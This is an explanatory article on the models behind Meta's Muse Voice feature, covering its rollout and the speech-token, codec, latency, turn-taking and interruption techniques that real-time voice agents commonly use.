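# Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar: the models behind Meta's Muse Voice

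## Muse Voice and the two models behind it

Muse Voice lets users talk with Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Muse answers aloud while an animated character on the screen moves its mouth and face along with the answer. The feature uses two AI models: Muse Realtime Voice handles the spoken dialogue, and Muse Realtime Avatar generates the animation. Meta showed the models at its Connect conference in September 2026 and began releasing them to users in the United States on November 5, when it published the announcement *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026).

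### What a user gets

Users start a voice conversation by tapping a phone icon in the top-right corner of the Muse app on a phone, the web or a Mac. WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice*, a press-release copy of Meta's announcement, describes three displays: voice only, the avatar beside the written conversation, and the avatar full screen. Users can interrupt Muse, and they can choose from hundreds of voices (Meta's examples are a New Yorker and a pirate) and switch at any time. The avatar reacts while the user is speaking, which Meta presents as a sign that Muse is following along.

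*能和Muse打视频电话了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 智东西, describes two of Meta's videos about the feature. In one, a woman asks Muse to play a hiring manager and then to email the recruiter and confirm a date. Muse, in a cowboy hat, asks about her background. She mentions ten years in sales, an MBA and a coffee start-up, and Muse advises her to open with the start-up because it shows ownership. In the other, set in a kitchen, Muse suggests restaurants, offers a recipe that mixes Italian and Mexican cooking, puts pasta and cheese products on the screen and asks whether to invite a friend who runs a restaurant nearby. Meta made both videos as promotion, so they are better evidence of the feature's intended use than of how well it usually works.

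The rollout covered only the United States at first, as Gangwar (2026) confirmed a day later in *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*. Muse itself was not yet available in Apple's Canadian App Store, according to Blake (2026) in *Meta's Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*. Meta restricts Muse to people aged 18 and over, as ABC News reported when Muse launched, in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

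### Muse and its makers

Muse is an AI agent, which means it carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before it sends an email or buys something. The written version looks like a text thread. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can name their agent, give it an avatar and customize how it communicates. Each agent runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud. Muse Voice therefore differs from an ordinary chatbot's voice mode because the agent may be able to act on the user's email account or shopping basket.

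Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's most advanced AI, builds the Muse models under the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. The family began in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a general model that can reason, work with images and use tools, presented in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reported that Muse Spark powered the Muse agent at launch. In October the lab introduced two stronger models in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Meta planned to bring them into the agent, starting with subscribers, according to 智东西. "Muse" on its own refers to the agent that people use, while Muse Spark and Muse Wonder are general models that the agent draws on.

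Meta published a technical post about the two realtime models during Connect. Its central point, according to 智东西, is that the system uses the same speech tokens, small numerical codes for slices of speech, for both the sound and the picture. Muse Realtime Voice generates the tokens, and the system turns them into the voice the user hears and feeds them to Muse Realtime Avatar to drive the picture. Sharing the tokens keeps the character's lips and expression in step with the sound.

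### From preview to release

Before Muse, Meta offered spoken conversation in Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot. An earlier version of the Meta AI app included a demo of full-duplex speech, which lets a system listen and speak at the same time. Users could turn the demo on and off, and Meta warned that the demo had no access to real-time information and might behave inconsistently.

On May 12, 2026, Meta moved the chatbot's voice conversations to Muse Spark. TestingCatalog's *Meta to release Muse Spark in Voice Mode and Meta Glasses* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which said users could interrupt, switch topics or change languages while talking. An update to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) on the same day advertised faster voice responses. Users were still talking to the chatbot rather than to a personal agent.

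On September 1, Meta released Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech-to-text model that does not reply to the speaker. KNTS's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time dictation on Mac* describes it as the lab's first real-time model for perceiving audio. Meta announced the Muse agent on September 8. Muse Voice made its first public appearance later that month at Connect, the company's annual conference.

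That was on September 23 in the US. Meta's *Save the Date* put the conference on September 23 and 24 in Menlo Park, California, with an evening keynote, and AsiaOne's *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026) places the keynote on Wednesday, September 23. The Chinese report gives September 24, which is consistent with the US date because an evening in California is already the next day in Beijing.

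During the keynote, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held a live conversation with his own Muse, a character named Agrippa in a white robe and a laurel wreath. According to 智东西, Zuckerberg told the audience that the team had trained a new real-time model so that Muse could generate matching animation while it talked, and that users would be able to describe the voice they wanted and adjust its speed and accent. A live exchange is harder to polish than a finished video, but a single conversation on the company's own stage is limited evidence of how well the system works with an unfamiliar speaker in a noisy room.

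People in the audience could not yet call their Muse that way. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*, an Associated Press story, wrote that users "will be able to have" real-time voice conversations and video chats. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says Zuckerberg promised voice "soon". Four days after the keynote, Shabanov (2026), in *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse*, found that Meta was still preparing voice calls in the browser. The release came on November 5, 43 days after the keynote.

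In its November announcement, Meta described voice conversations on its AI glasses and the Muse Charm as "coming soon" and gave no date for either. It had announced at Connect that Muse would come to the glasses (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*). It had also shown the Charm, a small standalone gadget that users can talk to, with a screen that displays their animated agent. NDTV likened it to a keychain or a Tamagotchi, and Meta expected to ship it before the end of 2026.

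### Tokens, cascades and latency

Understanding how such a system works requires a few ideas from speech technology. The examples below use invented numbers, not measurements of Muse.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are items from a fixed list of codes. A text model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", each with its own number in the list. A speech token is a discrete code for a short slice of speech, and a second program, the decoder, turns a string of these tokens back into audio. If a system uses 25 tokens for each second of speech, a two-second reply is 50 tokens long.

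An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on the ones before it. Given "The cat sat on the", a text model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, perhaps "mat", adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_T, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

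The vertical bar means "given". Generating a spoken reply in order lets the system start playing the first sounds before it has generated the last. But at 25 tokens per second of audio, the model must produce a token every 40 milliseconds on average, or the audio will run out and the voice will stutter.

Systems that converse aloud can be built in two broad ways. A cascade chains three parts: a speech recognizer transcribes what the user said, a text model composes an answer, and a speech synthesizer reads the answer aloud. If a user sighs and says "Fine, book it," the recognizer passes on only the words, so the text model gets no sign that the user is unhappy with the choice. The second approach uses a model that takes in and generates speech directly, which can, at least in principle, respond to the sigh and answer in a sympathetic voice. Cascades still have practical advantages, because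 engineers can replace one part without retraining the others, and the text in the middle is easy to check, store and pass to a tool that makes the booking.

The speech tokens are not enough to place Muse Voice in one of these categories, because both a model that generates speech directly and the synthesizer at the end of a cascade may produce them. Muse Voice Transcribe does not settle the question either. It could serve as the recognizer at the start of a cascade, but Meta sells it as a separate product, and its existence is no evidence that Muse Voice depends on it.

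Response latency is the time from the end of the user's speech to the first sound or picture of the reply. If a user stops talking 10.0 seconds into a call and the answer begins at 10.8 seconds, the latency is 0.8 seconds, however long the answer lasts. In a simple cascade, the delays add up. If the transcript takes 0.3 seconds to finish, the text model takes 0.4 to produce its first words and the synthesizer takes 0.2 to voice them, the latency is 0.9 seconds. Designers reduce this delay by overlapping the stages, so that the synthesizer voices the first phrase while the text model is still generating the second. A direct model has fewer handovers. Both designs must still detect whether the user has finished or only paused, which engineers call endpointing, and waiting to be more certain adds latency.

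An animated character makes latency more complicated to measure, because the first sound and the first matching frame may arrive at different times. A latency figure for Muse Voice is hard to compare with others unless its publisher says which one it timed.

### Meta's own documents

Most public information about the two models comes from Meta, which sells them, in documents written for quite different purposes.

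- The newsroom post of November 5 is a product announcement. It is the best source for what users get and where, and it says almost nothing about how the models work.
- The research post, "Bringing Your Muse to Life", is the technical account, on the website of Meta's AI researchers. The newsroom post links to it where it names Muse Realtime Avatar. The description of the shared speech tokens reached the press from Meta's technical writing, though its authors were still describing their own employer's product.
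- Executives' posts on X show the feature in use. Wang had a Muse named Euler, a white puppy in a green jacket, play a boss worried about the number of memes that Wang had been posting; 智东西 recounts how the puppy asked whether this was happening during working hours. Such clips are real conversations, picked by people with every reason to pick good ones.
- Help pages are instructions for users. They are useful for settings and for the choices people have over their data, and companies seldom use them to explain a model's design.

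The newsroom post's only technical reference is the research post. It does not link to a scientific paper or a model card, the document where a developer usually describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits.

Developers can already use Muse Wonder and Muse Voice Transcribe, two other models in the family, through the Meta Model API, which lets outside programmers send requests to Meta's models. Hall, writing at the Apple news site 9to5Mac, gives a price of $3 per 1,000 minutes of audio for Muse Voice Transcribe. A list of models on Meta's developer site includes Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Glimmer, Muse Image and Muse Voice Transcribe, but not Muse Wonder or the two realtime models. Because Muse Wonder is missing, the list evidently dates from before October 12, so it can't be used to tell whether Meta opened the realtime models to developers after the November release.

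## How Muse Realtime Voice produces speech

Muse Realtime Voice generates "what to say" and "how to say it" at the same time, according to *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), a story from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. For example, if a user nervous about dinner with a new boss asks whether the restaurant has confirmed, the model would generate the words "Yes, you're booked for seven" together with their pace, their pitch and perhaps a little reassurance. The model's speech tokens then go to the decoder that makes the sound and to the avatar.

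Neither IT之家 nor 智东西 gives the model's size, its training data, the languages it speaks or its relation to Muse Spark. Published research on similar systems shows how the other steps usually work, though Meta may do some of them differently.

### Turning sound into codes

A microphone turns sound into samples, numbers that record the air pressure at successive instants. Speech models commonly work with 24,000 samples per second. A two-second reply therefore contains 48,000 samples, too many for a large language model to generate one at a time in two seconds.

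An audio codec shortens the list. Its encoder, a neural network, cuts the sound into short frames and reduces each frame to a vector, a small set of numbers that describe its sound. The codec compares each vector with a codebook, a table of standard vectors, and keeps only the number of the closest entry, which is the speech token. To get sound back, the decoder looks up the entry for each token and rebuilds the waveform from the sequence.

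One entry is usually too rough a match, so many codecs correct it in stages. Suppose a single number, 7.3, describes the frame. The first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, so the codec picks 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, so the codec picks 2, which reduces the error to 0.3. The frame now has two tokens, and the decoder adds their entries together to get 7. Engineers call this residual vector quantization. Each extra codebook improves the sound but adds one more token per frame for the language model to predict.

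*Moshi* (Défossez et al., 2024) describes a codec of this type, Mimi, which Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, built for a conversational model. Mimi divides speech into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 per second, and represents each frame with eight tokens. Each token is one of 2,048 codebook entries and so takes 11 bits. A second of speech therefore takes 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits, compared with 384,000 for uncompressed 16-bit audio at 24,000 samples per second.

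Compression on that scale loses some detail. Engineers train the encoder, codebooks and decoder together to make the rebuilt sound resemble the original, and the system works best on sounds that were common in the training recordings. If laughter was rare, the codebooks may have no good match for it, in which case the generated laughter will sound bad however capable the language model is. In Muse, any nuance that the tokens fail to capture would also be missing from the character's face, unless the avatar model receives it another way.

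Some recent speech synthesizers don't use discrete tokens. One is VoxCPM2, a two-billion-parameter model from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, described in *Meta Muse Spark vs VoxCPM2* on the product-comparison site Ship or Skip. Tokens are attractive because a language model already works by picking items from a fixed list. Developers can add the speech codes to that list and continue training the model on recordings with transcripts. The model then produces speech the same way it produces text.

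### Generating words and delivery together

The probability formula for text extends to a model that generates both kinds of token. Write u for the user's audio, wₜ for the text token at step t, and aₜ for the speech tokens of the frame at that step. For a complete reply:

P(w, a | u) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ, aₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, u)

The sign ∏ stands for the product over all the steps. At every step the model takes account of the user's audio, the text so far and the sound so far. (In a system that listens while it speaks, u also grows from step to step.) A common arrangement puts the text token first within each step:

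P(wₜ, aₜ | past, u) = P(wₜ | past, u) × P(aₜ | wₜ, past, u)

Here "past" means the earlier tokens of both kinds. The current word influences the sound, and the sound already produced influences the words that follow. If the reply has begun slowly and gently, the model is less likely to continue with a brisk "all sorted".

The two-second answer about the restaurant takes 2 ÷ 0.08 = 25 steps if each frame lasts 80 milliseconds. That is Kyutai's frame length, used here as an example because neither press account gives Muse's. The answer's five words and their punctuation come to about eight text tokens, so at the other 17 or so steps the model emits a blank in the text channel while the sound of the current word continues. With eight speech tokens per frame, the answer contains 200 speech tokens.

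Running a large network 200 times in two seconds would take a lot of computation. Moshi runs its large network only once per frame, which gives it 80 milliseconds for each step, and uses a much smaller network to fill in the frame's eight tokens.

The text channel helps Moshi answer questions correctly, even though the user hears only the sound. Défossez and colleagues asked Moshi general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset aloud, and it answered about 23% correctly, compared with 7% for a version without the text channel. Text expresses the meaning of a reply in a few tokens, and a model that has learned most of its facts from writing can draw on them more easily when it generates text along with the speech.

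### Three ways to build the system

A single model of this kind is one of three common designs. Another is a cascade of speech recognizer, text model and speech synthesizer. Kyutai has built both. The project page for its *Post-training speech models for better interactivity* (2026) lists Unmute under "Cascaded Voice" and Moshi under "Speech-Native".

The remaining design pairs a language model with a separate speech generator. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Xu et al., 2025) describes such a system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Thinker takes in audio and produces text. Its Talker produces speech tokens from that text and from the Thinker's internal state, the numbers from which the Thinker computes each word. If the internal state reflects worry in the user's voice, the Talker can use that information even if the text doesn't convey it.

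| Design | What the words depend on | What the sound depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A transcript of the user's speech, and earlier words | The words | Unmute |
| One model for text and speech | The user's audio, and all earlier words and sound | The same, plus the current word | Moshi |
| Language model with a speech generator | The user's audio, and earlier words | The words, the language model's internal state and earlier sound | Qwen2.5-Omni |

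The single model has the fewest steps between question and answer. Défossez and colleagues calculated a minimum delay of two frames, or 160 milliseconds, for Moshi and reached about 200 milliseconds in practice. A cascade has more handovers, even when its stages overlap. In the paired design, the generator also has to wait for the first words. However, the large model runs only about eight times for the restaurant reply instead of 25, because the smaller generator produces the frames.

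The plain cascade is worst at handling tone of voice. *TokTalk* (Zhao, Pan and Singh, 2026), a paper on animating faces directly from a voice model's tokens, partly blames the chain of separate stages for the robotic expressions and stilted conversation of current avatars. The transcript wouldn't show that the user asking about the restaurant sounded nervous, so the synthesizer would get no cue to sound reassuring. Engineers can have the recognizer add a label such as "anxious" and the text model include an instruction about tone for the synthesizer. A label is a crude summary of a voice, but it may be enough for confirming a reservation. A model that takes in the audio directly won't necessarily respond to the worry in it, unless its training included cases where the same words in a different tone called for a different answer.

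The order reverses on reasoning. The text model from which Kyutai built Moshi answered 56% of TriviaQA questions correctly in writing, while Moshi answered 23% correctly aloud. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin et al., 2025) found a much wider gap on harder material, with a leading text model scoring 74.8% on competition mathematics and its voice counterpart 6.1%. The paper also tested a system in which one model reasoned and another spoke the result. This system beat the voice models but stayed well below the text model, and what it said sometimes didn't match the reasoning. Developers have since replaced the products in that test, so the figures show the size of the gap in 2025 and can't be applied to Muse.

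Part of the penalty comes from having less time to respond. A text model can generate thousands of tokens before it answers, but a voice model that has to start talking within a second can't, unless it says something else in the meantime. Speech also takes many more tokens than writing to express the same thought, and recordings of people reasoning carefully aloud are scarcer than written explanations.

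Developers have responded by bringing text models back in. In April 2026 Kyutai introduced MoshiRAG, which lets Moshi get help from a text language model on difficult questions. Readable intermediate text is also useful for an agent that sends emails and buys things, because other software can act on the text before it is spoken. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version of the Thinker and Talker in which software between the two can, for example, insert a search result or run a safety filter. In a single model that emits words and sound in the same step, a filter has almost no time to act before the user hears the word.

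### Which design Meta's description fits

IT之家 describes content and delivery as generated together, which fits a single model most naturally. The description fits a plain cascade poorly, because a cascade produces the words of a phrase before determining how to say them.

Muse Realtime Voice may still be a language model paired with an attached speech generator. Meta could use the name for both parts together, and a journalist could fairly write that the combined system produces words and delivery at once.

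A less obvious reading is that "what to say" and "how to say it" both refer to parts of the speech tokens. In Mimi, the first of the eight tokens in each frame mostly carries the speech sounds, and therefore the words, while the other seven carry the character of the voice and finer detail. If Muse's codec has a similar division, this reading is possible, and a separate text model might still have composed the answer beforehand. Based on the press evidence, a single model is the most likely design, but that evidence is only one sentence in a news story.

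The two Chinese accounts describe the model's output, but not whether it receives the user's audio directly or works from a transcript. Users could test this by saying "Great, thanks" to Muse several times warmly and several times with obvious sarcasm. Replies that differed consistently with tone would rule out a cascade that passes on only the words, but not one whose speech recognizer also labels emotion.

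It is also unclear how Muse Realtime Voice is connected to Meta's general models. At its launch in April 2026, Muse Spark accepted text, images and speech but returned only text, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Such a model could do the listening and reasoning in a paired system. So when Meta moved its chatbot's voice conversations to Muse Spark in May, another component must have produced the sound, unless Meta had changed the model by then.

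Meta could have built Muse Realtime Voice by adding speech tokens to Muse Spark and training it further, by attaching a speech generator to Muse Spark, or by training a smaller conversational model that hands difficult requests to a larger one. The system must produce every frame on time, which favors a small model for at least part of the work.

It is also unclear which languages Muse Realtime Voice can speak. TestingCatalog reported in May that the chatbot switched languages, but this is weak evidence because Meta released Muse Realtime Voice six months later and may have trained it on a different range of languages.

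### Choosing and changing a voice

In November, Meta announced hundreds of ready-made voices. In that announcement, it did not mention creating voices from a description or controlling speed and accent, both of which Zuckerberg had promised at Connect, so those features may not have been part of the first release.

Developers usually handle a choice of voice by adding the chosen voice, c, as another condition on the prediction, so each step becomes P(wₜ, aₜ | past, u, c). Systems differ in what c consists of.

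For a preset, c can be a vector that the model learned for a particular speaker during training. It can also be a short recording, which the system converts to speech tokens and places before the reply. The model then tends to continue in the same voice, much as a text model continues in the style of its prompt. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang et al., 2023) showed that three seconds of speech were enough to recognizably imitate a speaker who wasn't in the training data. With this method, adding a preset voice requires a good recording but no new training.

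To learn to create voices from text descriptions, a model needs recordings paired with descriptions of how the speaker sounds. Few recordings come with a description such as "an older woman with a low voice, speaking slowly". Lyth and King (2024), in *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations*, automatically labeled 45,000 hours of speech for traits including accent, pitch and speaking rate, then trained a speech model on the result. The OpenBMB synthesizer also creates voices from text descriptions, according to Ship or Skip. Many voices match any one description, so a user who asks twice for a "calm, friendly baritone" may get two different speakers. A system that lets people keep a voice they like therefore has to save the voice itself as well as the description.

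Developers can control speaking speed in two ways. They can make speed part of c, so that the model generates fewer frames for the same words. A 25% increase in speed shortens the two-second reply to 1.6 seconds, or 20 frames. They can also compress the finished sound without raising its pitch, which takes little compute and no training. But Muse's avatar takes its timing from the speech tokens, so if the system shortened only the sound, the lips would fall behind unless it also sped up the video. Meta therefore has a reason to prefer the first method, which generates the right number of frames from the start.

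Accent is harder to isolate. It changes vowels, consonants and rhythm together, and most people in a training set speak with only one accent, so a model may learn the accent as part of the speaker's voice. If it is asked to change a speaker's accent from Dublin to Texan, it may also make the voice sound more like a particular Texan in its training data. Developers reduce this problem by training on recordings of people who can speak in several accents, or on artificial examples.

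Meta's examples, the New Yorker and the pirate, mix these properties, since both suggest an accent, a temperament and perhaps a vocabulary. A convincing pirate says "aye" instead of "yes", which changes the words as well as the sound. A model that generates words and sound together can control both with one setting. A cascade would need two: an instruction to the text model to write like a pirate, and a matching voice in the synthesizer. With only the second, the user would hear ordinary English in a pirate accent. Meta does not specify in the announcement whether the choice of voice affects Muse's wording.

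It is also unclear how much work the "hundreds" of voices took. Meta may have recorded hundreds of people, or it may equally have combined fewer speakers with a range of styles. Thirty speakers with ten styles each would give 300 options. Kyutai gave Moshi only one voice. An actor recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, and the lab used them to create training conversations so that Moshi would sound like the same speaker whether it whispered or shouted. A product with hundreds of voices needs the same consistency in each of them.

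In an autoregressive model, the speech generated so far can make it harder to change the voice during a call. If the voice changes from a New Yorker to a pirate, the new c specifies the pirate, but every step is also conditioned on the earlier speech in the New Yorker's voice, which the model tends to continue. A developer can remove the old speech tokens from the model's input and keep the text, so that the conversation continues without the old voice. Neither press account describes how Muse handles the switch.

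### Tests of speech quality

Neither account includes a formal test of how Muse sounds. Researchers normally use several tests, because each one misses something. In one, listeners rate the naturalness of short clips from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. Scores from different studies are hard to compare, because listeners judge each clip partly against the others they have just heard. Direct comparisons, in which listeners hear two systems say the same thing and choose one, rank systems more reliably.

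To measure intelligibility, researchers run a speech recognizer over the output and calculate the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words intended. If the intended sentence is "Yes, you're booked for seven" and the recognizer returns "Yes, you're booked for eleven", the rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. An error on "for" would count the same, although it wouldn't give the user the wrong time. Other software compares a clip with a reference recording to check that the voice has stayed the same.

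These methods come mostly from systems that read a given text aloud. They don't test whether the delivery suits the conversation, though making it do so is the main reason to generate words and delivery together. A clip of "you're booked for seven" in a bright sales voice could score well for naturalness and still be wrong for a nervous user. Testing this requires listeners who also hear the user's side of the conversation. Preferably, the test would also include a version of the same model that doesn't receive the user's tone, to show how much difference the tone makes.

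The public evidence so far is informal. 智东西 gathered comments from X within a day of the release, including one from a user who praised the range of voices and how well the sound matched the picture. People who post about a feature on its first day are self-selected, and none of those comments compares Muse with another system.

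## How the system handles turns, interruptions and background tasks

A spoken agent has to keep deciding whether to talk, listen or stop. A user might say, "Book a table for Friday," pause for a second and add, "or Saturday, if they're full." If Muse answers during the pause, it talks over the second half of the request, but always waiting longer would slow every exchange. While Muse is talking, the microphone may pick up a cough, an "mm-hm" or a "no, wait," and Muse should stop only for the last.

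Users can interrupt Muse, but Meta doesn't explain in its November announcement how Muse detects an interruption or the end of a turn. Other developers have published several methods for both, and Meta may use one or more of them.

### Detecting the end of a turn

The simplest method is a timer. A small program labels each moment of the microphone signal as speech or silence, and the system ends the turn after a set length of silence. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its Realtime API, which developers use to build voice agents, gave a default of 500 milliseconds. That would cut off the user who paused for a second before "or Saturday". A timer of 1.2 seconds would let that user finish, but everyone would wait at least that long for every answer, even after a plain "yes". Meta puts Muse's whole delay at about 870 milliseconds, according to IT之家, so Muse probably doesn't use a fixed timer that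 long, unless Meta started measuring after the timer ran out.

People manage much better. Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 200 milliseconds (*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, 2009). Preparing even a single word takes longer than that, so listeners must predict when the question will end and start preparing their answer before it does.

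Learned endpointing gives software some of this ability. A model trained on recorded conversations estimates the probability, p, that the user has finished, using the words, the intonation or both. "Book a table for" is incomplete however long the silence after it lasts. The developer still has to decide how sure the system should be before it answers. Raux and Eskenazi (2009), in *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems*, treated this as a comparison of expected costs. In a simplified version, cutting in on the user costs C, and waiting a moment longer after the user has finished costs W. The system should answer when

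(1 − p) × C < p × W, which means p > C / (C + W)

If users mind an interruption four times as much as a short extra wait, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. A developer might raise C when a request involves a purchase.

*Voice Activity Projection* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2022) describes a model that predicts further ahead, forecasting who will be talking over the next two seconds. It divides that time into four intervals for each of two speakers. Each interval either contains speech or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, and the model assigns a probability to each. A system using it can start preparing a reply before the user stops talking. It can also recognize a likely "mm-hm", because the forecast shows a short burst of speech followed by silence from that speaker.

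Full-duplex models don't need a separate detector. Kyutai's Moshi takes in a frame of the user's audio and generates a frame of its own every 80 milliseconds throughout the call. While the user talks, most of Moshi's frames are silent. It takes a turn by generating speech instead, and the two voices can overlap, as they do between people. Moshi learned its timing from recordings, so engineers have no single threshold to adjust when the timing is bad.

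Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) compared systems in *Full-Duplex-Bench* by playing each one recordings of a user and counting how often it started talking, excluding brief murmurs. A good system rarely starts talking when the user pauses mid-turn and nearly always does when the user has finished. Roy and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on *PersonaPlex*, an Nvidia model they made by further training Moshi on about 1,200 hours of telephone conversations and on synthetic dialogues.

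| System | Took the floor during a pause (lower is better) | Took the floor after the user finished (higher is better) | Average delay after the user finished | Responded to an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98% | 94% | 0.27 s | 100% |
| Freeze-Omni | 48% | 34% | 0.95 s | 87% |
| Gemini Live | 31% | 66% | 1.30 s | 89% |
| PersonaPlex | 43% | 91% | 0.17 s | 95% |

Moshi replied quickly, but it started talking about as often when users paused as when they finished, so little of its speed came from recognizing the end of a turn. Freeze-Omni, which attaches a learned turn detector to a text model, often failed to answer at all. Google's Gemini Live was better at distinguishing pauses from finished turns, but it took more than a second to reply. PersonaPlex has Moshi's architecture and handled pauses far better without replying more slowly, which suggests that much of Moshi's trouble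 came from its training data. PersonaPlex still started talking during 43% of the pauses. All four systems are older than Muse Voice, and neither Meta's announcement nor the Chinese press accounts give a score for Muse on a test of this kind.

### Interruptions, murmurs and noise

A system that accepts interruptions has to listen while it talks, and the loudest sound at the microphone may be its own voice from the phone's speaker. Echo cancellation reduces this echo by taking the audio the device is playing, estimating how the speaker and the room change it, and subtracting the result from the microphone signal. When the estimate is poor, the leftover sound can resemble a person repeating the assistant's words.

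Meta (2025) described its audio software for full-duplex assistants about a year before it released Muse Voice. It said that sounds such as echo, background noise and side conversations can falsely trigger an assistant, and it used several layers of audio processing to address this. The same problems arise when people use Muse Voice on a phone in a kitchen, though Meta may have changed the software since.

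Even a clean recording of the user's voice can leave their intention unclear. "Right" can mean "go on" or, said sharply, "enough". A cautious system might lower its volume at the first sound, keep talking for a few hundred milliseconds and stop only if more words follow. A user who wants it to stop then has to listen a little longer. Version 1.5 of *Full-Duplex-Bench* tests four kinds of overlap separately: a real interruption, a murmur of agreement, the user talking to someone else, and other people's speech in the background. A system that stops at every sound would pass only the first test.

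Many systems generate audio faster than they play it, so a real interruption usually leaves part of the reply unplayed. Suppose Muse has prepared "I found two tables, one at seven at Luigi's and one at eight-thirty at the Oak," and the user breaks in after "Luigi's" to say "take that one." The system has to stop the sound and the picture, discard what it hasn't played, and correct its record of the conversation so that Muse's turn ends at "Luigi's." The language model may book the Oak if the record keeps the full sentence, or offer Luigi's again if the record ends too early, at "two tables."

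OpenAI's Realtime API has a command for this correction. The developer's program reports how many milliseconds of the reply it has played, and the server cuts the stored audio at that point. A model like Moshi, which generates speech at the speed of playback, has very little to discard.

### Whether Muse Voice is full duplex

Meta promises "fluid conversations in real time", which could describe several designs. It does not call Muse Voice "full duplex" in the November announcement, and neither IT之家 nor 智东西 uses the term for it.

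Users can interrupt Muse, but that doesn't show whether Muse Realtime Voice is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Even if the model can only do one at a time, a separate detector could monitor the microphone and stop playback. The avatar is more suggestive evidence because it reacts while the user is still talking. If speech tokens alone drive the picture, Muse Realtime Voice must keep generating them during the user's turn, as a full-duplex model does. But Meta may also send the user's audio to the avatar model by another route, or trigger a nod with a simple rule.

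Users could test this by asking Muse to say "stop" at the first mention of a fish, then reading it a long list of animals without pausing. A system that waits for the end of the turn would not say "stop" until the user had finished the list.

Meta did use the term for the earlier demo in its Meta AI app, released when the app launched in April 2025. According to Meta, the demo generated speech directly instead of reading out written answers. A Meta help page says the demo added pauses, filler words and expressions to mimic natural conversation. It also warns that some of the chatbot's features might not work in the demo, including generating images, saving details about the user and using those details in its answers.

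By May 2026, Meta had announced voice conversations with Muse Spark and promised, in a passage TestingCatalog quotes, that Meta AI could generate images and pull up recommendations from Reels and maps while the user talked. None of these documents connects the demo's model with Muse Realtime Voice, so the demo shows only that Meta had working full-duplex technology more than a year before it released Muse Voice.

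### Muse Voice Transcribe

Meta's best-documented component for listening is its speech-to-text model, Muse Voice Transcribe. It takes in audio in 80-millisecond segments, the same length as Moshi's frames. It transcribes the words, separates the speakers and detects when someone has finished speaking, without a second program to process the result. According to 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac*, it can tell speakers apart in recordings with more than 20 voices. Meta trained it on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 of them at launch.

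Combining transcription and endpointing in one model makes sense because the user's words can help show whether they have finished speaking. If a user pauses after "my number is five five five", a timer detects only silence, while a model that has just transcribed those words can predict that more digits are likely. Speaker separation could also help by preventing a voice on the television from prolonging the user's turn.

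Live transcription adds its own delay. If a user asks for "a flight to Port…", the next syllable distinguishes Portland from Porto, and a model that transcribes the word too early has to guess. Muse Voice Transcribe waits longer on hard words than on easy ones. Kyutai's speech-to-text models have fixed delays of half a second for the smaller model and 2.5 seconds for the larger, more accurate one. When the smaller model predicts that the user has finished, Kyutai's system shortens the wait by processing the last half-second of audio at about four times normal speed, which takes roughly 125 milliseconds.

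Muse Voice Transcribe has a word error rate of 3.1%. If errors were independent, it would transcribe a 15-word request without a mistake about 62% of the time (0.969¹⁵). But errors cluster in unusual names and noisy passages, so probably more requests are flawless and the rest contain more errors. The rate doesn't measure endpointing, because a transcript can have every word right even if the model ended the turn in the wrong place.

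No available source shows that Muse Voice uses this model. 9to5Mac lists three uses for it: dictation in Meta AI for Mac, the Muse Code product, and outside developers' software. Meta doesn't mention it in the November announcement. It would still be an obvious choice for transcribing users' speech. If their spoken words appear in the written conversation beside the avatar, some component has to transcribe them, even if Muse Realtime Voice works directly from the sound.

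### Working while the conversation continues

Users can give Muse a task during a call and keep talking. In Meta's trip-planning example, the user thinks aloud about a city and a place to stay, and Muse picks up the task from what they say and works on it while they talk.

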